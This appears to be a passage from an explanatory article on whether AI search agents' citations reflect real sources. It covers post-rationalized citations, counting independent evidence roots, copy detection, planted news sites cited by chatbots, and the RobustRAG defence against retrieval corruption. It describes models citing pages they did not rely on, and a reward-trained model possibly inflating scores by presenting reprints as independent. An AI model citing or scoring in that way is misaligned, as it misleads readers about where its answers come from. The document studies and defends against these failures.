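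A page can also lead the agent to write a sentence that the page doesn't support, as it would if the agent misread "customers" in the newspaper as "homes". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds the sources that led the model to write it.

### Removing the source

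The simplest test is to remove the cited passage from the model's input and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model probably depended on the passage. If it stays the same, the model may have taken the fact from another page or from memory both times, or it may have used the passage the first time and one of these the second time.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) measures this in two ways. Let C be all the text the model received, E the cited part, and p(r | X) the probability that the model writes statement r given text X.

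- Necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- Sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

High necessity means the statement becomes much less likely without the cited text. Sufficiency near or above zero means the cited text alone makes the statement about as likely as all the text together does, or more likely. In the Averton case, the newspaper's necessity would probably be near zero, because the other two pages also contain the number.

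Chuang and colleagues generated ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest sum of the two measures. This raised a small model's citation score from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100, and adding training raised it to 79.1. But GPT-4o produced those scores by judging whether the citations supported the statements, so they don't show that the model relied more on the sources it cited.

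### Altering a fact

Changing a fact is usually more informative than removing it, because the page and the model's memory then lead to different answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use this procedure:

1. Find a value, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
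3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, count the answer as coming from the passages. If it gives the original, count it as coming from memory. Discard unclear cases.

The test covered six open models, with 800 questions for each. Of the answers that could be classified, between 1.2% and 15.7% came from the model's memory rather than the passages, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

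The rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller change gives a better estimate. An early version of the test left the titles unedited, so the model could read the original date there, and the test wrongly counted that as memory. The rate for this model at the default setting was 18.7% in that version, compared with 8.2% once the titles were edited.

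Models usually follow the page even when they can produce the correct fact without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when given the edited passages, it kept that value for only 13.2% of those claims. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model tested gave the altered value along with the original and a warning that the source looked wrong.

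Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment classifiers, the small models that check support, did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with it. That explains the problem for ordinary pages but not this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. The cited passage therefore no longer contained the value in the answer, and a good classifier should have detected the mismatch. The result is better evidence that the classifiers were weak. A support check can't detect post-rationalization when the page and the memory agree, but this is clear without an experiment.

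### Planting the model's own words

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations, rather than the answers, of Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, which is trained to answer from documents with citations. They asked it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and gave it five short passages for each.

The researchers took a few words that the model had written with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document. They treated such a citation as a sign of post-rationalization, because a few words without context are not evidence for anything.

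| Document that received the words | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These shares cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the model repeated the original statement. The study tested one model and had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added words.

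In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited his Wikipedia article. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

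For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions and in 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% of cases on three other datasets. These rates are far below 57%, but they don't refute the original results because the model, the prompt and the scoring all differed. They show that no single rate applies to all systems.

The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited these documents somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, because the researchers had chosen documents that already had a citation. The high rate with the planted words is therefore not evidence that they attracted citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the same claim, planting the words raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.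 The 55% in the original study is hard to interpret without a similar control.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points. The test used fixed passages, though, so the agents might behave differently when they run their own searches.

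If a model's citation moves to the passage where words were planted, that doesn't prove the answer came from memory. The model may have read about the Joker in Ledger's article both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite one that now contains the right words. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains a moved citation.

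Research on a model's internals gives some support to the idea that answering and citing are partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and then an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal state between the runs. Citing depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Strengthening the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. They studied one small model and didn't trace how it produces the answers, so the two processes may overlap more than these results suggest.

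### Estimating influence from random removals

Removing one passage at a time misses facts that several passages share. ContextCite removes random combinations instead. Suppose the model received d sentences. Let v be a list of d ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a sentence and 0 removes it, and let f(v) be the probability that the model writes the original statement from what is left. The algorithm is:

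1. Choose v at random and compute f(v).
2. Convert the result to g(v) = log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))). Unlike a probability, g can take any value, which makes it easier to fit with a linear formula.
3. Repeat for n random choices of v.
4. Fit g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d with LASSO, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero.
5. Use the weight wᵢ as the influence of sentence i.

A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method needs fewer removals than there are sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with 32 removals for 98 sentences. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which developers of leading closed models generally don't provide in the required form.

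A hypothetical case with each Averton page as one source shows how this handles repeated facts. In this example, the model writes 4,200 with probability 0.95 if at least one page remains and 0.01 if none does. Removing any single page doesn't change the probability, so testing one page at a time gives all three an influence of zero. Across the eight possible combinations of pages, g is −4.60 when no pages remain and 2.94 in the other seven, and an ordinary linear fit gives each page a weight of about 1.9.

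Removing pages at random therefore shows that the pages matter, but not which one the model relied on when it had all three. The fit is also poor, because a sum of separate weights can't represent a case where any one of the pages is enough.

In tests on three datasets, ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sentences as well as or better than the alternatives, including methods based on the model's attention. But in a test on one model, Abbas and colleagues found it no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. The two findings are compatible because, if a fact is both in the model's memory and on a page, removing the page may have little effect, whichever one the model used.

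### Changing one number in Averton

Suppose the engineer changes 4,200 to 3,100 in the stored copy of the local newspaper's article and runs the agent's last step again. The national site and the outage API still have 4,200.

| New response | What it shows |
|---|---|
| "3,100", citing the newspaper | The model took the number from the newspaper, despite two pages with a different one |
| "4,200", citing only the other pages | The model can get the number elsewhere, but may have used the newspaper the first time |
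| "4,200", still citing the newspaper | The newspaper citation is wrong in this run, so the original one is doubtful too |
| "The newspaper has 3,100, but the API has 4,200" | The model read both, but either could have determined the original answer |
| Another number, or none | Very little |

The second response is consistent with faithful citation, because the definition by Wallat and colleagues allows a model to switch to other evidence when a page changes. The third would also fail a support check, so the edit has exposed a problem that couldn't be seen while all the pages agreed.

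The engineer could then change the number on all three pages, including in headlines and search previews. If the agent still answered 4,200, it must have taken the number from memory or from a copy she had missed. For a storm that happened after the model's training, a missed copy is much more likely. She should also repeat the test several times with the unedited pages, since some answers vary from run to run.

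### Building the link in

Some systems add citations after the answer is finished. One method in *MedCite* has a model write a medical answer without citations, then retrieves documents for each statement. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the documents arrive too late to affect the answer. They can still help a reader, but "related evidence" would be a more accurate label than "source". Asking the model to cite as it writes makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

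Another approach, used in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), is to pick out short pieces of the sources first and then write from them, so each sentence already has its evidence attached. The short extracts cut the time people needed to check facts by almost 50%. In a comparison in *LAQuer* (2025), the extracts averaged only 36 characters, but more of the words in the output had no attribution.

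If the writing step receives only the selected quotations, the model can't take facts from pages outside the selection, but it can still take them from memory. It may also have picked quotations to fit an answer it was already likely to give. The engineer can test for reliance on memory by altering a quotation before the writing step and checking whether the answer changes.

Some APIs return the exact passage that each citation refers to. If the software copies the passage directly from the stored document, the model can't invent or misquote it. However, the passage may not support the sentence that cites it, and the model may not have used it.

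### Is support enough?

A reader who finds a fact on the cited page has a reason to believe it, however the model arrived at it. People also cite convenient references for things they already know. For a single claim that somebody will check, this is a good argument for caring only about whether the source supports it. Faithfulness isn't always desirable either. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, one model followed an edited page and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

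The argument is weaker when readers rely on the citations without opening them, as many do. These readers assume a cited answer reports what the search found. If the model answered from memory, the search may have had no effect, and the system could fail on questions where its memory is out of date. Its accuracy on familiar facts would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

Choosing the answer first can also hide disagreement between sources. Suppose a search returns ten pages, and eight give a figure of 3,100 while two give 4,200. A model that has already chosen 4,200 can cite the two that agree, and both citations will pass a support check. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. Readers would then at least know that the answer wasn't based on the search.

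## Counting independent sources instead of links

The number of links matters less than the number of evidence roots, the original observations or reports behind them. If eight of ten pages report that 3,100 customers lost power and two report 4,200, most people would believe the eight, though these may all repeat one early estimate while the other two come from people who counted separately.

### How much another report adds

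Suppose a source would report a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it's false. A report is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the claim's odds by 4. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it's false. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.25.

| What the reader has seen | Odds | Probability |
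|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One report | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two independent reports | 4 | 0.80 |
| Three independent reports | 16 | 0.94 |
| One report and two copies of it | 1 | 0.50 |

The copies add nothing, because a source that copies everything would have printed the first report whether or not it was true.

Many sources copy only some of the time. Suppose the second source copies from the first in half of cases and reports independently in the rest. If the claim is true, both report it with probability 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72. If it's false, both report it with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. The two reports multiply the odds by 0.72 / 0.12 = 6, whereas two independent reports would multiply them by 16. The reader's probability rises to 0.60 instead of 0.80.

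More generally, if the second source copies with probability k, its report multiplies the odds by (k + 0.8(1 − k)) / (k + 0.2(1 − k)). At k = 0.9 this is about 1.07, so agreement from an outlet that copies nine stories in ten adds almost no evidence.

Silence can also be evidence. In this model, a source that looked into the claim and didn't report it divides the odds by 4, so three such sources would cancel out three independent reports. But most websites never looked into the Averton storm, so their silence doesn't change the odds.

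The values 0.8 and 0.2 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a local newspaper on the night of a storm. The model is still useful for comparing bodies of evidence. It also makes clear that sources are independent only if an error by one doesn't make the same error by another more likely. Two reporters who have never met can fail this condition if they both rely on the same faulty map.

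### Why copies can't beat their root

Copies of a report can't justify more confidence in its claim than the original does, no matter how many there are. If the copiers looked only at the original when deciding what to print, then, given the original, the copies are equally likely whether the claim is true or false. By Bayes' rule, seeing the copies after the original therefore doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. A reader who has only the copies can't justify more confidence either, because the copies show at most that the original exists.

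Careful reporting has the same limit. Suppose several newspapers each phone the utility, and each has a 95% chance of correctly reporting whether the utility gave the figure of 4,200. With the numbers above, one newspaper's article raises the reader's probability from 0.20 to 0.46, and a second raises it to just under 0.50. More calls can't raise it above 0.50, the value for hearing the utility directly, because they only confirm what the utility said and add no evidence about how many customers had no power.

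The limit no longer applies if whoever copies the claim also checks it. If an editor reprints the story only after driving around Averton to look for dark streets, a true story is more likely to appear in her paper than a false one. Her drive is a second evidence root, even if she prints the original article word for word.

### Tracing a claim to its root

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, give instructions for tracing roots that a person could also follow. For each cited source, the judge asks where its support for the claim ultimately comes from. The judge then groups the sources by root and counts the groups. Several clues suggest a shared root:

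- **Shared text.** Long identical passages usually mean that one page reprints the other or that both reprint a third.
- **Credits and bylines.** Phrases such as "according to AP" identify the upstream source, and a news agency's name may appear beside the reporter's or in place of it.
- **Press releases.** Two articles may paraphrase the same announcement in different words, with the same quotations.
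- **A common dataset.** Two charts drawn from one government database have one root, as do two queries to the same API.
- **A common organization.** A company's website, app and social media accounts count as one source.
- **Identical figures.** If two articles both give exactly 4,187 dark houses, copying is a likelier explanation than two separate counts that happened to match.

Sources have different roots if people gathered the evidence separately, through different interviews, experiments or measurements, even if it concerns the same event. An original report and a later analysis also have different roots if the analyst did some checking of her own. A page whose author only writes that "multiple outlets report" something has no root of its own, so the judge groups it with whatever it summarizes.

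Counting websites can't replace counting independent sources. When Zhao and colleagues defined independence as support from different websites, almost every real set of sources passed, so the test was uninformative.

### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Many websites that copy information don't credit the source. Database researchers ran into this problem when trying to merge conflicting records from many websites, a task known as truth discovery. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed detecting copiers by the errors they share. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), a comparison of such methods, credits the 2009 paper with the first Bayesian model to account for copying.

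The example in the 2009 paper has five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only source A is right about all five scientists. Sources D and E copied from C, and E made a copying mistake.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
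| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Without D and E, it gets everyone right except Carey, because the three remaining sources each give a different answer for him. Giving more weight to sources with a better record then selects A's answer for Carey.

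The method can detect copying because there is usually one true value and many false ones. Two independent sources will often agree on the truth, but they will seldom make the same mistake. Let ε be the chance that a source gets a value wrong by itself, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of values that a copier copies. Comparing two sources changes the odds that one depends on the other as follows:

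| What the two sources have | Multiply the odds of dependence by | With ε = 0.2, n = 10, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c | 1.125 |
| The same false value | cn/ε + 1 − c | 25.5 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.5 |

Suppose any two sources have a 0.2 probability of being dependent before they are compared. Sources C and D share three false values and two true ones, which raises their probability above 0.999. A and B share three true values and differ on two, which lowers their probability to 0.08. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes this as a strength of the approach, because two accurate sources can agree often and still count as independent.

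This calculation requires knowing which values are true, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore start with a guess at the true values, estimate which sources copy from which, reduce the copiers' votes, choose the true values again, and repeat. A source that copies from one other source gets 1 − c of a vote, because it may have found some of its values itself.

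*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) made the method fast enough for thousands of sources. In its example about state capitals, two sources that shared three wrong answers (Atlantic City, New York and Miami) and one correct answer had a 0.00004 probability of being independent, while two others that shared four correct answers had a probability of 0.79. The paper also cites an earlier study of websites with stock prices and flight times, in which copy detection fixed half the errors that remained after simple voting.

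*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that shared mistakes don't reveal copying from a good source. Five news outlets that always reprint an accurate news agency would share few errors, so they could pass as independent. When the agency eventually makes a mistake, all five will publish it at once.

The method also needs to compare the sources on many facts, and an agent with one question about Averton has only one fact to compare. A developer could compare the outlets' earlier stories in advance, but to check a single claim, she will usually have to rely on the text and credits of the pages.

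### How often news outlets copy

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their software broke the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least about 60% of all the runs that appeared in either article. By this test, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet.

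The researchers call this a lower bound because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' copies were missing from it. The software also made false matches. Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled with an AI assistant's help, 27 shared only standard text such as a login notice. Removing such text before the comparison got rid of nearly all the false matches in the sample and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

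| Why the articles matched | Pairs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Both carry the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets have the same owner | 40 |
| One outlet licensed the article, or both licensed it from a third | 22 |
| Both reproduce the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

News agency stories are the best-known kind of copied article, and their credits often make them easy to spot. Shared ownership and licensing together produced more of the matches than agency stories did, and a reader may need to know who owns each newspaper to recognize those matches.

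Reworded copies are much harder to find. The software linked 92% of articles to a version with the credit removed and the text cut, as a newspaper might print it. It linked none of the 200 articles to a version rewritten by any of three language models. Anyone with a language model can now turn one article into ten that share almost no phrases.

### Whether AI judges count copies as confirmation

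Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies as separate evidence. They invented people and outlets, wrote 80 false claims, such as a person's birthplace, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models couldn't have known the answers, so they had to rely on the reports. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
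|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Copies strongly affected the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so part of the effect came from using different outlet names. Adding more copies didn't always increase acceptance. With ten, it fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

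A model that reasoned correctly about the note would treat three copies like one report, but none of the four models tested did. Llama 3.2 and phi4 effectively ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, although it had accepted 64% of them on a single report. It also rejected all the true claims when they came with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources. The yes-or-no format exaggerated the problem, because when the model could also answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note.

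Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded more to notes that lowered its confidence than to notes that should have raised it. Labelling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut acceptance from 1.00 to 0.36, but falsely labelling identical copies as independent made no significant difference. This caution protects against false stories, but a mistaken note could also lead the model to reject a true one. The four models are small or date from 2025, so newer ones may handle copies better.

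### Showing the judge one report per chain

If a judge can't discount copies, the software can remove them first. Metales and colleagues grouped linked articles into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report from each. They tested this on a simulated system that keeps learning from the news and uses a judge to decide which claims to accept. Acceptance of false claims that spread through copies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. The judges also accepted fewer true claims, by up to 4.2 points on average.

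In a more realistic test, they inserted the claims into about 15,000 real news articles and ran the copy detectors on them. They added a second detector for this test because comparing text can't find rewrites. It calculates what share of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article are missing from the earlier one. If fewer than 40% are missing, it treats the later article as a copy.

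| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |

The figures for reprints are too favourable because the researchers had found those reprints with the same text detector. The figures for rewrites don't have this problem. Removing copies also lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had accepted some of them only because they were repeated.

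The second detector caught 91% of phi4's machine rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of 63 pairs of ordinary news articles that came from the same source, such as an agency story or an interview. Reporters who rewrite a press release usually add a name or figure of their own, which leads the detector to classify their articles as independent. This kind of dependence is common in the news, so software that relies on either detector will still count too many sources.

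Missing even one copy also matters if a system accepts any claim with two chains, because the missed copy looks like a second source. If a detector has a 92% chance of linking each of ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. In the simulation, the two-chain rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims but only half of the true ones, because the other half came from a single source. Neither detector can help when separate outlets agree on a false story without copying each other.

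### Independence in the answers of a search assistant

Zhao and colleagues looked for sources with a common origin in 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All the answers had already passed the service's own correctness check. For each answer, a judge model went through up to six layers of questions and stopped at the first failure, which determined the answer's label.

| Layer | What the judge checks | Label on failure |
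|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim cites a real page on the right subject | 1 |
| 2 | At least two cited pages support it | 2 |
| 3 | Those pages have at least two evidence roots | 3 |
| 4 | The answer acknowledges any real conflict between the pages | 4 |
| 5 | If the pages agree, the answer doesn't overstate or understate them; if they conflict, it identifies which source takes which side | 5 |
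| 6 | If they conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, dates and consistency | 6 |

An answer that passes every layer it reaches gets label 7. Layer 2 uses the same kind of support check as citation scores, and layer 3 adds a check for whether the sources are independent.

The most common failure was at layer 3, where the citations for the main claim led to several pages with only one root. This happened in 85 answers (33.2%). Another 32 answers ignored a conflict between their sources. Only 23 had no valid citation and 4 relied on one page, so a program that only counted citations would have missed most of the problems. Another 85 answers passed every layer. The answers came from one service and were mainly in Chinese, so the rate may be quite different for other services or languages.

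The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make these judgments. They wanted to use it as a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers during training so that the other model learns to write better ones. Qwen3-4B chose the right label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before training. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger model, scored 86.6% but wrote more than six times as much text per judgment. The researchers built the test cases to fit particular labels and discarded 332 on which human experts disagreed with the expected result, so Qwen3-4B may be less accurate on ordinary answers.

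Next, they used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of search results. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after training, and the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
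| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

Much of this gain came from the model learning to cite at all, since 166 fewer answers failed at layer 1. More answers failed on independence at layer 3, but only because far more reached it. Among those that did, the share with a single root fell from 43% (123 of 284) to 35% (172 of 488). The model probably got better at using independent sources, but by much less than a reader would infer from the average label.

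Training on a score can also teach a model to inflate it. If all the search results on a claim come from one press release, no honest answer can be labelled above 3, but a model might score higher by making the pages look independent. Zhao and colleagues describe a test for this called the honest ceiling. It selects the questions whose search results have only one root and counts the answers labelled above 3. Each of those must come from a mistake by the judge or from a model that has learned to present reprints as independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues report no result for this test, so some of the rise to 4.19 could be inflation.

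### Grading each step of the chain

Counting original sources leaves out what happened to the information on its way to the reader. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a method from the Islamic scholars who judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad. They recorded the chain of people who had passed on each report and graded every narrator for honesty and precision. In Raja's system, the narrators are websites, text-extraction programs and AI models, each graded separately for every subject area.

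A chain gets the grade of its weakest narrator, and a chain with a missing step counts as weak. A second chain can raise the grade if it has no narrators in common with the first, but only up to a fixed limit and only if at least one of the supporting chains is good enough by itself. The scholars also counted apparently separate chains as less independent if they all passed through one pivot narrator, called a *madār*.

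The weakest-link rule can rate long chains too highly. If each of four steps preserves a claim 90% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain preserves it only about 66% of the time, but the rule would give the chain the same grade as a single step.

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with four simulated narrators that corrupted between 1% and 18% of the claims they handled. The system blocked all 4,057 claims that had passed through a narrator graded "rejected". It also inferred suitable grades for three of the four narrators, but never graded the worst one because too few of that narrator's claims were in the grading sample. None of the claims it let through was corrupted, but it let through only 4.8% of claims, largely because its content check was inconclusive for most sentences.

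The corroboration test used matching sentences from two textbooks with different authors and publishers. Raja deliberately weakened one chain, and the system raised its grade in all 104 cases. This shows that the rule works as designed, but not that the upgraded claims were more likely to be true. Raja acknowledges that two textbooks could repeat the same old mistake and still count as independent.

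### One root in Averton

The three links in the agent's answer about Averton all lead back to the utility. The newspaper attributes the figure to the utility, the national site reprints the newspaper, and the API is the utility's own. Software that compares text would match the two articles but probably not the API's reply, which shares no sentences with them, so it would count two sources even though the words "the utility said" show that there is only one.

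With the probabilities from the start of this section, a reader who treated the three links as independent reports would be 94% confident in the figure, while a reader who traced them all back to the utility would be 50% confident. If the utility had counted a whole district twice, all three pages would give the same wrong figure.

A second root would have to come from someone who measured the power cut without using the utility's count, such as a company that runs its own meters or internet-connected devices in the town and can see how many went offline. Readings from the utility's smart meters wouldn't be enough, because its outage system may use the same meters.

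A survey of residents would also work. Suppose Averton has 14,000 homes, and 116 of 400 homes chosen at random report that they lost power. That is 29%, or about 4,060 homes, with a margin of error from roughly 3,400 to 4,700. The survey can't confirm the utility's exact figure, partly because it counts homes and the utility counts customers. It could still show that the figure is about the right size, and it would be the first evidence for the agent's claim about homes.

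The surveyor should take the number of homes from a census rather than from the utility's customer list, because an error in that list could affect both counts. She should also wait until the power is back, since people without electricity are harder to reach. Until someone does this survey, the agent should describe the two articles as repeating the utility's figure.

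## Checking claims when sources may be planted or coordinated

Counting evidence roots works best when errors spread by accident, such as when a utility miscounts or a reporter copies a wrong figure. It works less well when someone writes pages so that AI systems will find them. That person can publish many pages that make the same false claim, word each one differently, and keep every other fact accurate. A copy detector would find no shared text and no shared mistakes other than that claim.

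### How much agreement is worth

The earlier example had a reader who starts with a probability of 0.2, and sources that report a claim with probability 0.8 if it's true and 0.2 if it's false. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a single campaign wrote all the pages the search returned, and that it would publish the claim whether or not it was true. If all n pages report the claim, they multiply its odds by:

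(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Pages that agree | Probability if the sources are certainly independent | Probability with a 10% chance of a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Above 0.999 | 0.33 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each agreeing page after the third makes the claim less likely to be true. Honest sources sometimes miss a true story, so ten of them would all report it only about 11% of the time, while a campaign's pages always agree. The decline happens only if every page in the results makes the claim. However good the honest sources are, if there is a 10% chance of a campaign, no number of agreeing pages can multiply the odds that the claim is true by more than 10. To get past that limit, the reader has to find out who is behind the pages.

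Authors can also collude without copying. Ten people can write from the same instructions without seeing each other's work, and when sites each cover a different topic, a program has few shared facts to compare.

### Planted pages in chatbot answers

Shortly before the November 2026 US elections, reporters asked ChatGPT about close House races. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes one exchange in which they asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site looks like a local newspaper, but it has published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

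Ten sites posing as local news each promote a different Democratic candidate. They belong to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. Each candidate also has a second site with opinion articles urging people to vote for them, so a program that counts websites would find two sources per candidate. An answer that accurately repeated the Beacon's articles would also pass a check that its sources support it.

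The choice of search results can make a difference, since Huo (2026), the NPR reporter, adds that Google's products avoid promoting these sites.

NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, audited seven chatbots on election questions in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site styled as local news. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard's business benefits when people worry about unreliable news sources. The 48.2% is not an error rate, because a partisan site can be accurate.

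An earlier NewsGuard audit, from June 2024, did test for false claims. Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds* describes how NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each about 19 false stories. A Russian-linked network of fake newspapers, with names like The Houston Post, had published the stories. About a third of the responses repeated them as fact. Those chatbots are now obsolete, and the rate for ordinary questions would have been far lower because every prompt concerned a planted story.

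Chatbots may still do better than a page of search results. NPR reporters working with NewsGuard found that chatbots failed less often than search engines (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. AI answers and ordinary search results cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. However, a chatbot's answer may rest on one site, while search results let a person see several side by side.

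Language models have also made planted pages cheaper to produce. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews on questions that could affect people's money or lives. The summaries cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages had the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that weren't among the search results the researchers had collected. AI-written pages aren't necessarily false or planted, but a system that cites them more readily makes it easier for a campaign to get its pages cited.

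### Answering from each page alone

Most systems put all the search results into the model's context together, so a single planted page can affect how the model reads the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed keeping the pages apart. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that software has retrieved.) In its simplest form, their defence, RobustRAG, has three steps:

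1. Give the model the question and one page, and have it answer or write "I don't know".
2. Do the same for every other page separately.
3. Count the answers and return the most common one.

Each planted page now controls only one vote. Suppose a search returns ten passages, of which seven lead to the right answer, one leads to a rival answer and two give no answer. In the worst case, an attacker replaces passages that led to the right answer with ones that all support the rival answer.

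| Corrupted passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

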